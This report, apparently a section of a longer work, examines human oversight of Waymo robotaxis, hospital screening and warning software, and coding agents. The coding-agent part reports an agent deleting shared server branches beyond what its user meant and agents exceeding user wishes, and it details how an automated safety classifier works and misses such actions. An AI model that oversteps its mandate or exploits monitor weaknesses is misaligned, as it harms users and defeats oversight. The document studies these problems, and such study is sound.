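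Waymo finished updating the cars in November 2025, two months before the case in Austin. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had received no citations since March. To judge the update fairly, investigators will have to separate the incidents in which the car set off on its own from those in which an agent told it the signals were off. Preventing the second kind would mean changing the question, the images or the agent's training, or making the car rely less on the agent's answer.

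Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses were out, and Waymo refused, as Koopman noted in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He asks what should make a company take its cars off the road when they are known to be breaking a traffic law. Waymo would have lost some business by stopping during those hours, but doing so would have protected children without relying on the judgement of the car or the remote agent.

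### Closed freeway lanes

Remote assistance can't help with a problem the car doesn't recognise. Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times in April and May 2026, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. One passenger described signs, flashing lights and police in the distance as the car sped up. Waymo stopped using freeways, recalled nearly 3,900 cars to change their software, and later returned to freeways.

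On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On Interstate 280 the next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a *traffic break*, in which police weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

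On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the company's earlier corrections had not prevented the new incidents, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states too and filed two more recalls on 19 November.

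The first recall covers closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises the filings, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

The second concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo completed a software update for this fault on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

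#### Had the cars asked for help?

The published explanations do not settle this. The DMV's reported statement describes what the cars did on the road but not what they sent to remote staff, and AutoSpies' summary of the November filings mentions no request to them. The best clue is NHTSA's notice for the earlier construction-zone recall, which attributed the problem to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

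If a car didn't recognise the construction zone, nothing would have prompted it to ask for help. That would be a miss, and because nobody monitors the cars, no agent would have looked at the scene. If the car did recognise the zone but prioritised avoiding something else, it may have had no time to ask. At 65 mph, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds, and Waymo says that remote assistance isn't meant for avoiding collisions in real time. A car on a freeway can use an agent's advice only if it detects the closure well ahead or stops first.

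Time was less of a problem at the junction on 8 May because the car was already stopped. It could have waited a few seconds for an agent to say whether an officer was still directing traffic. But once the officer was out of sight and the way looked clear, the car detected nothing to ask about. A rule that an officer's stop signal holds until the officer cancels it would have kept the car in place without its having to ask an agent.

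The Burlingame incident also shows that cars running the same software can make the same mistake together. If three human drivers approach a closure, any of them might notice the cones, but three cars whose software fails to recognize the cones may all drive in. A fleet's failures to notice a hazard can therefore cluster, just as its requests to remote staff did during the power cut.

With no one in the driver's seat and no agent watching, the people who stepped in had no assigned role in the system. One was the officer who swerved in front of the car on Interstate 280. Remote staff have a role after an error, but only once someone or something has alerted them. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the car braked by itself. An agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor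 injuries.

Watching 3,000 cars continuously would take thousands of people, and the experiments on supervision suggest that they would do it badly. Waymo has chosen to keep testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so a person can again take over in a small number of cars. Under the ban, the other cars only have to identify freeways, which they can do reliably from their maps, rather than construction zones, which they may fail to recognise. The DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

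## Hospital systems that pick out cases for clinicians

Hospital patients already have doctors and nurses, so an AI system there often determines who gets more of the staff's attention. With a robotaxi, by contrast, a question to a remote agent may be the only way a person gets involved. Screening software can sort mammograms before a radiologist reads them, and ward software can warn staff that a patient seems to be getting worse. Most such systems look for danger to the patient, but few also look for signs that their own output may be wrong.

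### One reader or two

Two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram in breast screening, but Lund University notes that radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need two readers. The software, Transpara, scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist reads those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also marks suspicious areas for the radiologists.

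The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, in equal numbers, to this arrangement or to double reading without AI, as HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports. An early safety check covered the first 80,033 women. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, it found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and the medical reference service epocrates summarise the later results, which are clearer:

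| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Double reading takes two readings per woman, and a 44% cut leaves an average of 1.12, so only about one woman in eight can have had a second reader.

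Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define an *interval cancer* as one that screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The worry was that using fewer readers would let more of these cancers through. The AI-supported method passed MASAI, a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and credits AI with a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The two rates did differ by 12%, but the difference isn't statistically significant. With about 53,000 women in each group, it amounts to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that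 chance could explain.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers probably wouldn't have come to light before the next round. Finding them early may still help, and the European panel considers it a good sign that most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The interval-cancer results alone can't establish how much the women benefited.

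#### Risk of cancer and risk of error

MASAI routes mammograms by the risk of cancer, not by how uncertain each AI score is. The two are related when the scores are accurate, because a low score then means a second reader would probably find nothing. But outside the software's operating limits, a score can be both low and unreliable. Suppose the software misreads images from a clinic's new scanner and gives several tumours low scores. Those women's mammograms would then lose their second reader. A system that routed by uncertainty would send them to two readers because the images were unfamiliar to the software.

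Even on familiar images, a low score doesn't rule out cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites earlier tests in which Transpara correctly classified most of the cancers that screening had found, but only about half of the interval cancers. MASAI's main protection is that a radiologist still reads every mammogram, but the radiologist may pay less attention to areas the software hasn't marked, much as the nurses who monitored intensive-care cases followed misleading predictions.

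Other Swedish trials have added the AI's result later. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the human judgements independent but doesn't reduce the number of readings. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that used AI mainly to look for cancers people may have missed in women whom screening had already cleared. The researchers invited the 6.9% with the highest AI scores, and randomly chose which of those who agreed would have an MRI scan.

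### Choosing between the AI and the clinician

A system called CoDoC comes closer to flagging the AI's own limits. Dvijotham and colleagues at Google presented it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 as a practical form of learning to defer. It works alongside an existing diagnostic AI and needs the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the correct diagnosis for each past case. From these it learns whether the AI or the clinician was more often right at each score.

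Suppose that, among past mammograms scored below 0.1, the AI was right 99.5% of the time and clinicians 99%. Among those scored between 0.3 and 0.6, the AI was right 80% of the time and clinicians 90%. CoDoC would accept the AI's answer in the first range and defer to the clinician in the second. It can also accept the AI's answer when the score indicates a high risk of cancer, if the AI is very reliable at such scores.

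On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading and missed no more cancers. It also reduced clinicians' workload by 66%, more than MASAI did, because no clinician reads a mammogram when CoDoC accepts the AI's answer. This also makes a confident error more dangerous than in MASAI. If the AI gives a tumour a score of 0.05, CoDoC accepts the answer and no clinician can correct it.

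CoDoC's figures also come from past decisions, made when clinicians read every case. Clinicians might do better or worse if they saw only the cases it deferred. MASAI's rule is cruder, but a randomised trial has tested it with radiologists at work.

Later research on combining AI and clinician judgement has the same weakness. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, compared an AI with one emergency physician, then simulated two fixed rules for combining their opinions. When either opinion was enough to report a problem, the pair caught 90% of problems, but specificity fell to 90%, from 97% for the AI alone. When both had to agree, specificity rose to 99.5%, but the pair caught only 45% of problems. According to the study, missing a collapsed lung is much worse than an unnecessary check, and real physicians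 who saw the AI's answer might behave differently from the simulation.

### Nurses' concern as a warning signal

A warning has to reach hospital staff in time for them to treat the patient. Many early-warning systems rely on vital signs and laboratory results, which may change late. Nurses often notice smaller changes first, such as a paler face or slight confusion. They record some of these in the patient's electronic record, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* notes that other staff rarely look at such comments.

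CONCERN, a system from Columbia University and its partners, uses nurses' behaviour as a sign that a patient may be deteriorating. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives the examples of a nurse who checks vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires it only every six, and a nurse who holds back a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is near 60 instead of the usual 90. Every hour, the model processes the past 24 hours of records and estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. It shows the result as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. They can open the icon to see the reasons for the score and how it has changed.

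#### How the trial worked

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested this in four hospitals, two in each of two US health systems. They randomised hospital units instead of patients because everyone on a unit's staff would see the icons. Within each health system, a computer assigned units either to show the icons or to continue as usual. There were 37 units in each group. The trial lasted a year in each health system.

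Staff received training, but the hospitals did not change their rules on when to call for help, so nobody was required to act on a red icon. The researchers did not report what staff did after each warning. The clearest sign that staff acted differently is a rise in unplanned transfers to intensive care.

| First event in the hospital stay | Units with CONCERN | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 |
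| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 |
| Cardiac or respiratory arrest | 123 | 128 |
| All stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |

After adjusting for differences between the patients, Rossetti and colleagues estimated that the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of stays with CONCERN ended in death, compared with 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The average stay was also shorter, at 6.6 days instead of 7.2. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* refers to more than 60,000 patients, but the trial counted hospital stays, and some patients had several.

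#### What the 35.6% covers

The table counts only deaths that were the patient's first serious event. In each group, the four kinds of event and the patients discharged alive add up to the total number of stays, so each stay seems to count only once. If a patient moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there, the stay would count as a transfer, not a death. Because CONCERN increased transfers, the counted deaths could have fallen partly because more of the patients who died were counted as transfers.

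This probably doesn't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the units with CONCERN would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. They had 133 fewer deaths but only 58 more transfers, and sepsis and arrests were also less frequent. Even if all 58 additional transferred patients had died, a large difference in deaths would remain. But 35.6% may not be the reduction in all hospital deaths, which is how most readers will understand it.

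Patients also moved between units during their stay, and the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. If CONCERN flagged a patient who then moved to a usual-care unit and died there, the death would therefore count against usual care. The usual-care group also had more intensive-care units (12 versus 9), and its patients had slightly more coexisting illnesses, but adjusting for both hardly changed the estimate. Overall, the trial is good evidence that the warnings helped, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the benefit.

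#### A green icon on a busy night

CONCERN's icon shows the patient's level of risk, not how reliable the model is. The model depends on nurses having time to notice and record things, so a badly understaffed ward could produce fewer signs of concern just when patients are at greater risk. A green icon might then mean only that nobody had looked. The researchers also thought the icons themselves might change how nurses keep records, and originally allowed for a new version of the model every three months. A check after the first site's trial found no need for one.

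The system does some self-monitoring. A separate function checks that every type of data is arriving in its usual quantity and emails an alert if not, which can catch a broken data feed. In a few cases, the research team had to restart the hourly predictions by hand. The supplement doesn't describe a similar alert for nurses when a particular patient's score may be unreliable.

### Warnings that changed nothing

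An alert system can correctly identify patients at high risk without improving their outcomes. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), 10.4% of the patients with an alert died, compared with 1.2% of the others. But telling a nurse about the alert made no difference to how many of those patients died or went to intensive care. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* studied 571 patients and sent the alerts to a specialist emergency team instead. About 18% of patients went to intensive care whether or not the team received the alerts.

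One possible reason is that the 2013 alert went to the person most likely to be worried already, whereas CONCERN shows what nurses have noticed to the doctors who can change the treatment. The trials differ in too many ways to confirm this, but *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* also found a benefit when AI warnings based on patients' heart tracings went to physicians. In that trial of 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others.

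*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, argues that the benefit of these technologies may depend on the whole process of collecting data, interpreting it, telling someone and treating the patient. A hospital that buys a more accurate model will gain little if nobody is free to respond.

#### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known failure of a hospital warning system began with inaccurate predictions. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic patient record software, included a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before Wong and colleagues published an independent test of it in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

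Researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It raised an alert in 18% of them but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis about 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. A ward that relied on the model would have had many false alarms, as with a low alert threshold, and many missed cases, as with a high one.

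Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the health news outlet STAT, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that reacts to the order can score well in a test without giving the doctor new information. Another Michigan study, in 2024, found that the original model did little better than guessing on predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis.

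CONCERN also relies on staff behaviour, so it could have the same problem. It partly avoids this by passing information from nurses to doctors, who may not know about a nurse's extra checks. But a nurse who sees a red icon may learn only that they themselves are worried. The value of either model depends on how often it gives staff information they didn't have, which accuracy figures don't measure.

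### Dangerous readings that models ignored

All these systems depend on a model that responds when a patient's condition is plainly dangerous. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models do. The team, led from Virginia Tech, trained common types of model to predict deaths in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care records, then created artificial patient cases that any model should flag as dangerous.

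They started with the records of five real patients who had survived and had healthy readings. They replaced one reading, such as the breathing rate, with values from across the whole range in the original data, and left the rest unchanged. In other cases, they changed several vital signs together. This produced more than 177,000 test cases, including some with different levels of brain injury.

Twelve further cases had readings that grew worse over time. To make them, the researchers calculated which small changes to a healthy record would most increase a model's prediction error, made those changes, and repeated the process. This pushed the record towards the point where the model switches from predicting survival to predicting death. Two doctors reviewed all twelve cases and agreed that they should count as high risk.

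| Model | One dangerous reading recognised | Several dangerous readings recognised | Worsening patients recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM, which first handles each vital sign separately | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

The LSTM's lead in the last column may be partly due to the method, because the researchers used that model to decide which changes to make.

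Logistic regression did worst with several dangerous readings because it gives each input a fixed weight. If a low temperature raises the predicted risk, a high one has to lower it, so the model can recognise hypothermia or a fever, but not both. When the researchers raised six vital signs to dangerous levels, the model's estimate of the risk of death fell in every case.

The neural networks were capable of learning that both extremes are dangerous, but mostly did not. The channel-wise LSTM predicted almost no risk of death for some patients with severe brain injuries. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, responded more strongly than the LSTM but still failed to respond to dangerously slow breathing and high fever. Training the models on more examples of patients who had died, including artificial ones, helped very little.

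#### How a good average hides the gap

Developers usually set aside part of their data for testing, here 15% of about 21,000 stays. This test set has the same gaps as the training data. Most readings are close to normal, and only about 13% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right about 87% of the time. Suppose 20 of the roughly 3,200 test patients were breathing dangerously slowly and the model missed every one. Its accuracy would fall by only 0.6 percentage points, too little to notice in the overall score.

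The team found a similar gap in a model that predicts five-year survival in people with breast cancer. Studies using ordinary test data commonly report about 90% accuracy for patients who died, but the model got only 48.9% of the made-up cases right.

The made-up cases are harsher than real ones in some respects. A patient who breathes far too slowly for two days would normally show other signs of illness, so an otherwise healthy record may not match any real patient. The labels for nearly all the cases came from literature on normal ranges rather than a doctor's review. A real patient with one dangerous reading may well survive because staff would treat it, so a prediction of survival isn't always wrong. The models were also research versions, not products in use on wards. But several of them barely reacted to readings that would alarm any nurse, and the labels can't easily explain that.

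Pias and colleagues suggest applying medical rules before a case reaches the model. A rule could send anyone breathing fewer than eight times a minute straight to a clinician, whatever the model's score. Such rules amount to a written list of operating limits. Rules for trends over time are especially laborious to write. The researchers also suggest detecting patients who differ greatly from the training data, but warn that an overly strict detector would send clinicians more cases than they could examine.

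## Coding agents: questions, plans, approvals and interruptions

A coding agent is a program built on a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests code on a developer's instructions. Suppose a developer tells one to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The developer means the branches that exist only on their own computer, but there are others on a server that colleagues share. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which the agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

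The developer and the agent have four chances to prevent the deletion:

| Contact | In the example | Who has to notice the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The agent asks whether to include shared branches | The agent |
| Plan | The agent lists its intended steps and waits for the developer to accept them | The developer |
| Permission request | The agent shows the delete command and waits | The developer |
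| Interruption | The developer sees what the agent is doing and stops it | The developer |

When a coding agent asks a question, it flags a limit in advance. Plans and permission requests both let developers approve work before the agent does it, but a plan covers the whole task and a permission request covers one command. Developers usually interrupt an agent after something has started to go wrong. They also review the finished code, which works well for a badly written function but may be too late for a deleted branch.

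### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. People who get dozens of these requests a day tend to stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the company's study of how much protection the requests give.

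Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of *auto mode*, an automated check that blocks risky commands.

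The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring every command to pass both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers added little as a second safeguard because they refused only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

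Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more other requests refused it about 5% of the time. This fits older research on vigilance and reliable automation, but fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment at random. People who click through requests quickly reach the fiftieth sooner than people who read them, so the later group may include more of them. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because even early in a session testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

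#### How the automated check works

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since developers can review and undo such edits. Most other actions, including most commands, go to a separate language model, the classifier, which decides whether to block them. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

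When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. The person therefore gets far fewer requests, and each one is more informative because it follows repeated blocks.

Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. The quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the full check, which adds a careful stage, blocked 0.4%. But adding the careful stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

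In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the code's shared history. The user could still judge such cases better than the classifier, which has to infer what the user meant.

#### How far the comparison holds

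The testers had no such advantage. They were working outside their own projects and had no branches of their own to lose, so developers at their usual work may be more careful. But people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them, and the planted commands were meant to be obvious. The 13.6% is therefore an uncertain estimate of how developers behave in general. Even if their true rate were five times as high, it would still be below the check's 89%.

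The study also compares the check with how people usually approve commands, rather than with how well they could. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Few people seem to work that way. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with those requests switched off.

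A second comparison, from real use, is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

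Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so these shares don't measure how often harm occurs in either mode. Suppose the two modes have equal numbers of sessions, with 63 harmful ones each, all of them flagged. If the safety system flags 1,000 sessions in manual mode but 2,600 in auto mode, perhaps because long unattended runs look more suspicious, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode is no safer. Users also chose their own mode, possibly according to the task.

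Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it run longer. It published the results to support making auto mode the default. It made that change on 14 August for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

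In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of its plans. Anthropic presents this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They might well do so, because a plan arrives before the agent has done any work, the developer sees one plan instead of fifty commands, and a mistake in the plan affects everything that follows. If this is the explanation, a company could improve oversight by asking people to approve plans and leaving most commands to an automated check.

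But a rejection rate measures how often people disagree with the agent, not how well they catch its errors. People could reject plans far more often than permission requests without reading them any more carefully, because a plan contains more to disagree with. Developers object to 3% of permission requests. If they objected to individual decisions in a plan at the same rate, they would object to at least one decision in 39% of plans with 16 independent decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Plans may also be worse than commands. The agent often writes a plan before it has explored the code, whereas by the time it requests permission to run a test, the command is usually routine.

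Taste could also explain many rejections. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Some described drafting a plan with the agent over several rounds, asking why it wanted two classes or had arranged the folders in a certain way. One told the agent which approach to take whenever several would work. In such cases, rejecting a plan is a normal part of writing it and needn't mean the agent made a mistake. It also does little harm, because no work is lost.

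The interviews also support Anthropic's explanation. Developers put effort into plans because they expected it to save them reviewing and repairing code later. One said it was better to settle the design first than to change the code afterwards. They saw plans as a good place to step in, and also used them to get the design they preferred. The 39% probably reflects both, and the published figures don't separate them. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same technology company as the researchers, so other developers may use plans differently.

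An experiment could separate how closely people check from what they prefer by planting the same danger in plans and in commands. Some testers would see a plan with a step that deletes shared branches, and others would see the delete command on its own. Anthropic's study planted only dangerous commands, so it can't show whether people would have caught more than 13.6% of dangerous plans.

Plan approval can fail because the agent may not do what the plan says. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers relied heavily on the plan when they reviewed the finished work, and treated a good plan as evidence of good code. One developer read the plan and the result but ignored everything in between. In the example, a plan to "remove old branches that have already been merged" would look harmless, and the danger would be visible only in the command, which contains the server's name.

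### Questions and interruptions on harder tasks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares how often Claude Code asked for clarification with how often people interrupted it. The company had Claude sort 500,000 Claude Code sessions by the complexity of the user's goal. Both questions and interruptions became more frequent as tasks became more complex, but questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

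Claude also classified why each side stopped the work. The most common reasons were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
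| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

Many user interruptions have nothing to do with an error. About a third supplied context or a correction, and a well-timed question might have made some of those unnecessary. Agents also stop for varied reasons. An agent that lacks a password cannot continue, so stopping there takes much less judgement than recognising that "old branches" could mean two things.

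#### What changes with experience

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

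Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That would be a move from approval before action to intervention after error. The company cautions that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the product's default settings at the time made beginners more likely to approve each action.

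The increase in interruptions is also weak evidence of closer supervision. If experienced users' turns contain more actions, those users could interrupt a larger share of turns while interrupting less often per action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. That may be reasonable if the agent is doing well, but the study didn't measure how many errors people noticed or missed.

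The developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents work. They gave them small tasks and checked the results, often by seeing whether the code passed its tests. When they did notice a problem partway through, correcting the agent didn't always help. One developer found that the only remedy was to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting wastes more work on larger tasks, and approving each step is also less practical. On Anthropic's public service for software developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

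### Asking often and asking at the right moment

An agent that asks more questions on harder tasks seems to have some sense of its own uncertainty. But as Anthropic acknowledges, it could be asking about trivial details without asking for the information it needs to do the task correctly. To test whether an agent asks the right questions, researchers need tasks where they know what information is missing.

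*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 500 real software problems as vague summaries. Agents worked from the summaries and could question a simulated user who had the full description. When the instructions required them to ask, performance improved by up to 74% over working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full description. Without that instruction, the agents mostly guessed instead of asking.

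The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, so the agents could ask for information they could have found themselves. One model, Qwen 3 Coder, got the file locations and then searched the code for them anyway. It solved slightly fewer problems with this information than without it. To be useful, a question therefore has to be about something only the person knows, and the agent has to act on the answer.

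A harder test came from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks, half of them in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each had three to five gaps, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two instructions that contradicted each other. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions that targeted one of the gaps. These are the results for software engineering, where a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts:

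| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The sharp fall in the pass rate overstates how bad the models are at asking. An agent had to fill every gap to pass, and the researchers had removed tasks that could be passed with a lucky guess. If an agent has a 35% chance of noticing each gap, independently of the others, it will notice all four in a task only 1.5% of the time. The last two columns are a better measure, but they still show that the models missed most gaps and asked many irrelevant questions. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but also the lowest share of relevant questions, so the number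 of questions it asked would be a poor measure of its judgement.

The timing of questions mattered too. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had only the written request. Most gaps were found only after work had begun, which limits how many an agent can raise at the planning stage. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which uses tasks based on real freelance jobs, instead has the agent question the client first and then build the software without further guidance.

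Both experiments with results used simulated people who answered at once and never got tired of questions. Real developers may answer late, answer wrongly or not know. The models tested are also no longer the newest, and asking seems to be a skill that AI developers can train. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for well-aimed questions, and it then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on one type of task also improved its performance on the other.

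### Failures that nobody stopped in time

Incident records show what happens when these contacts between user and agent fail. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They define agents broadly, so the incidents involve chatbots and voice assistants as well as coding agents. They distinguished cases where a person was involved at each step from those where the agent took the lead.

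| Type of failure | Incidents | Person involved at each step | Agent took the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, and failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
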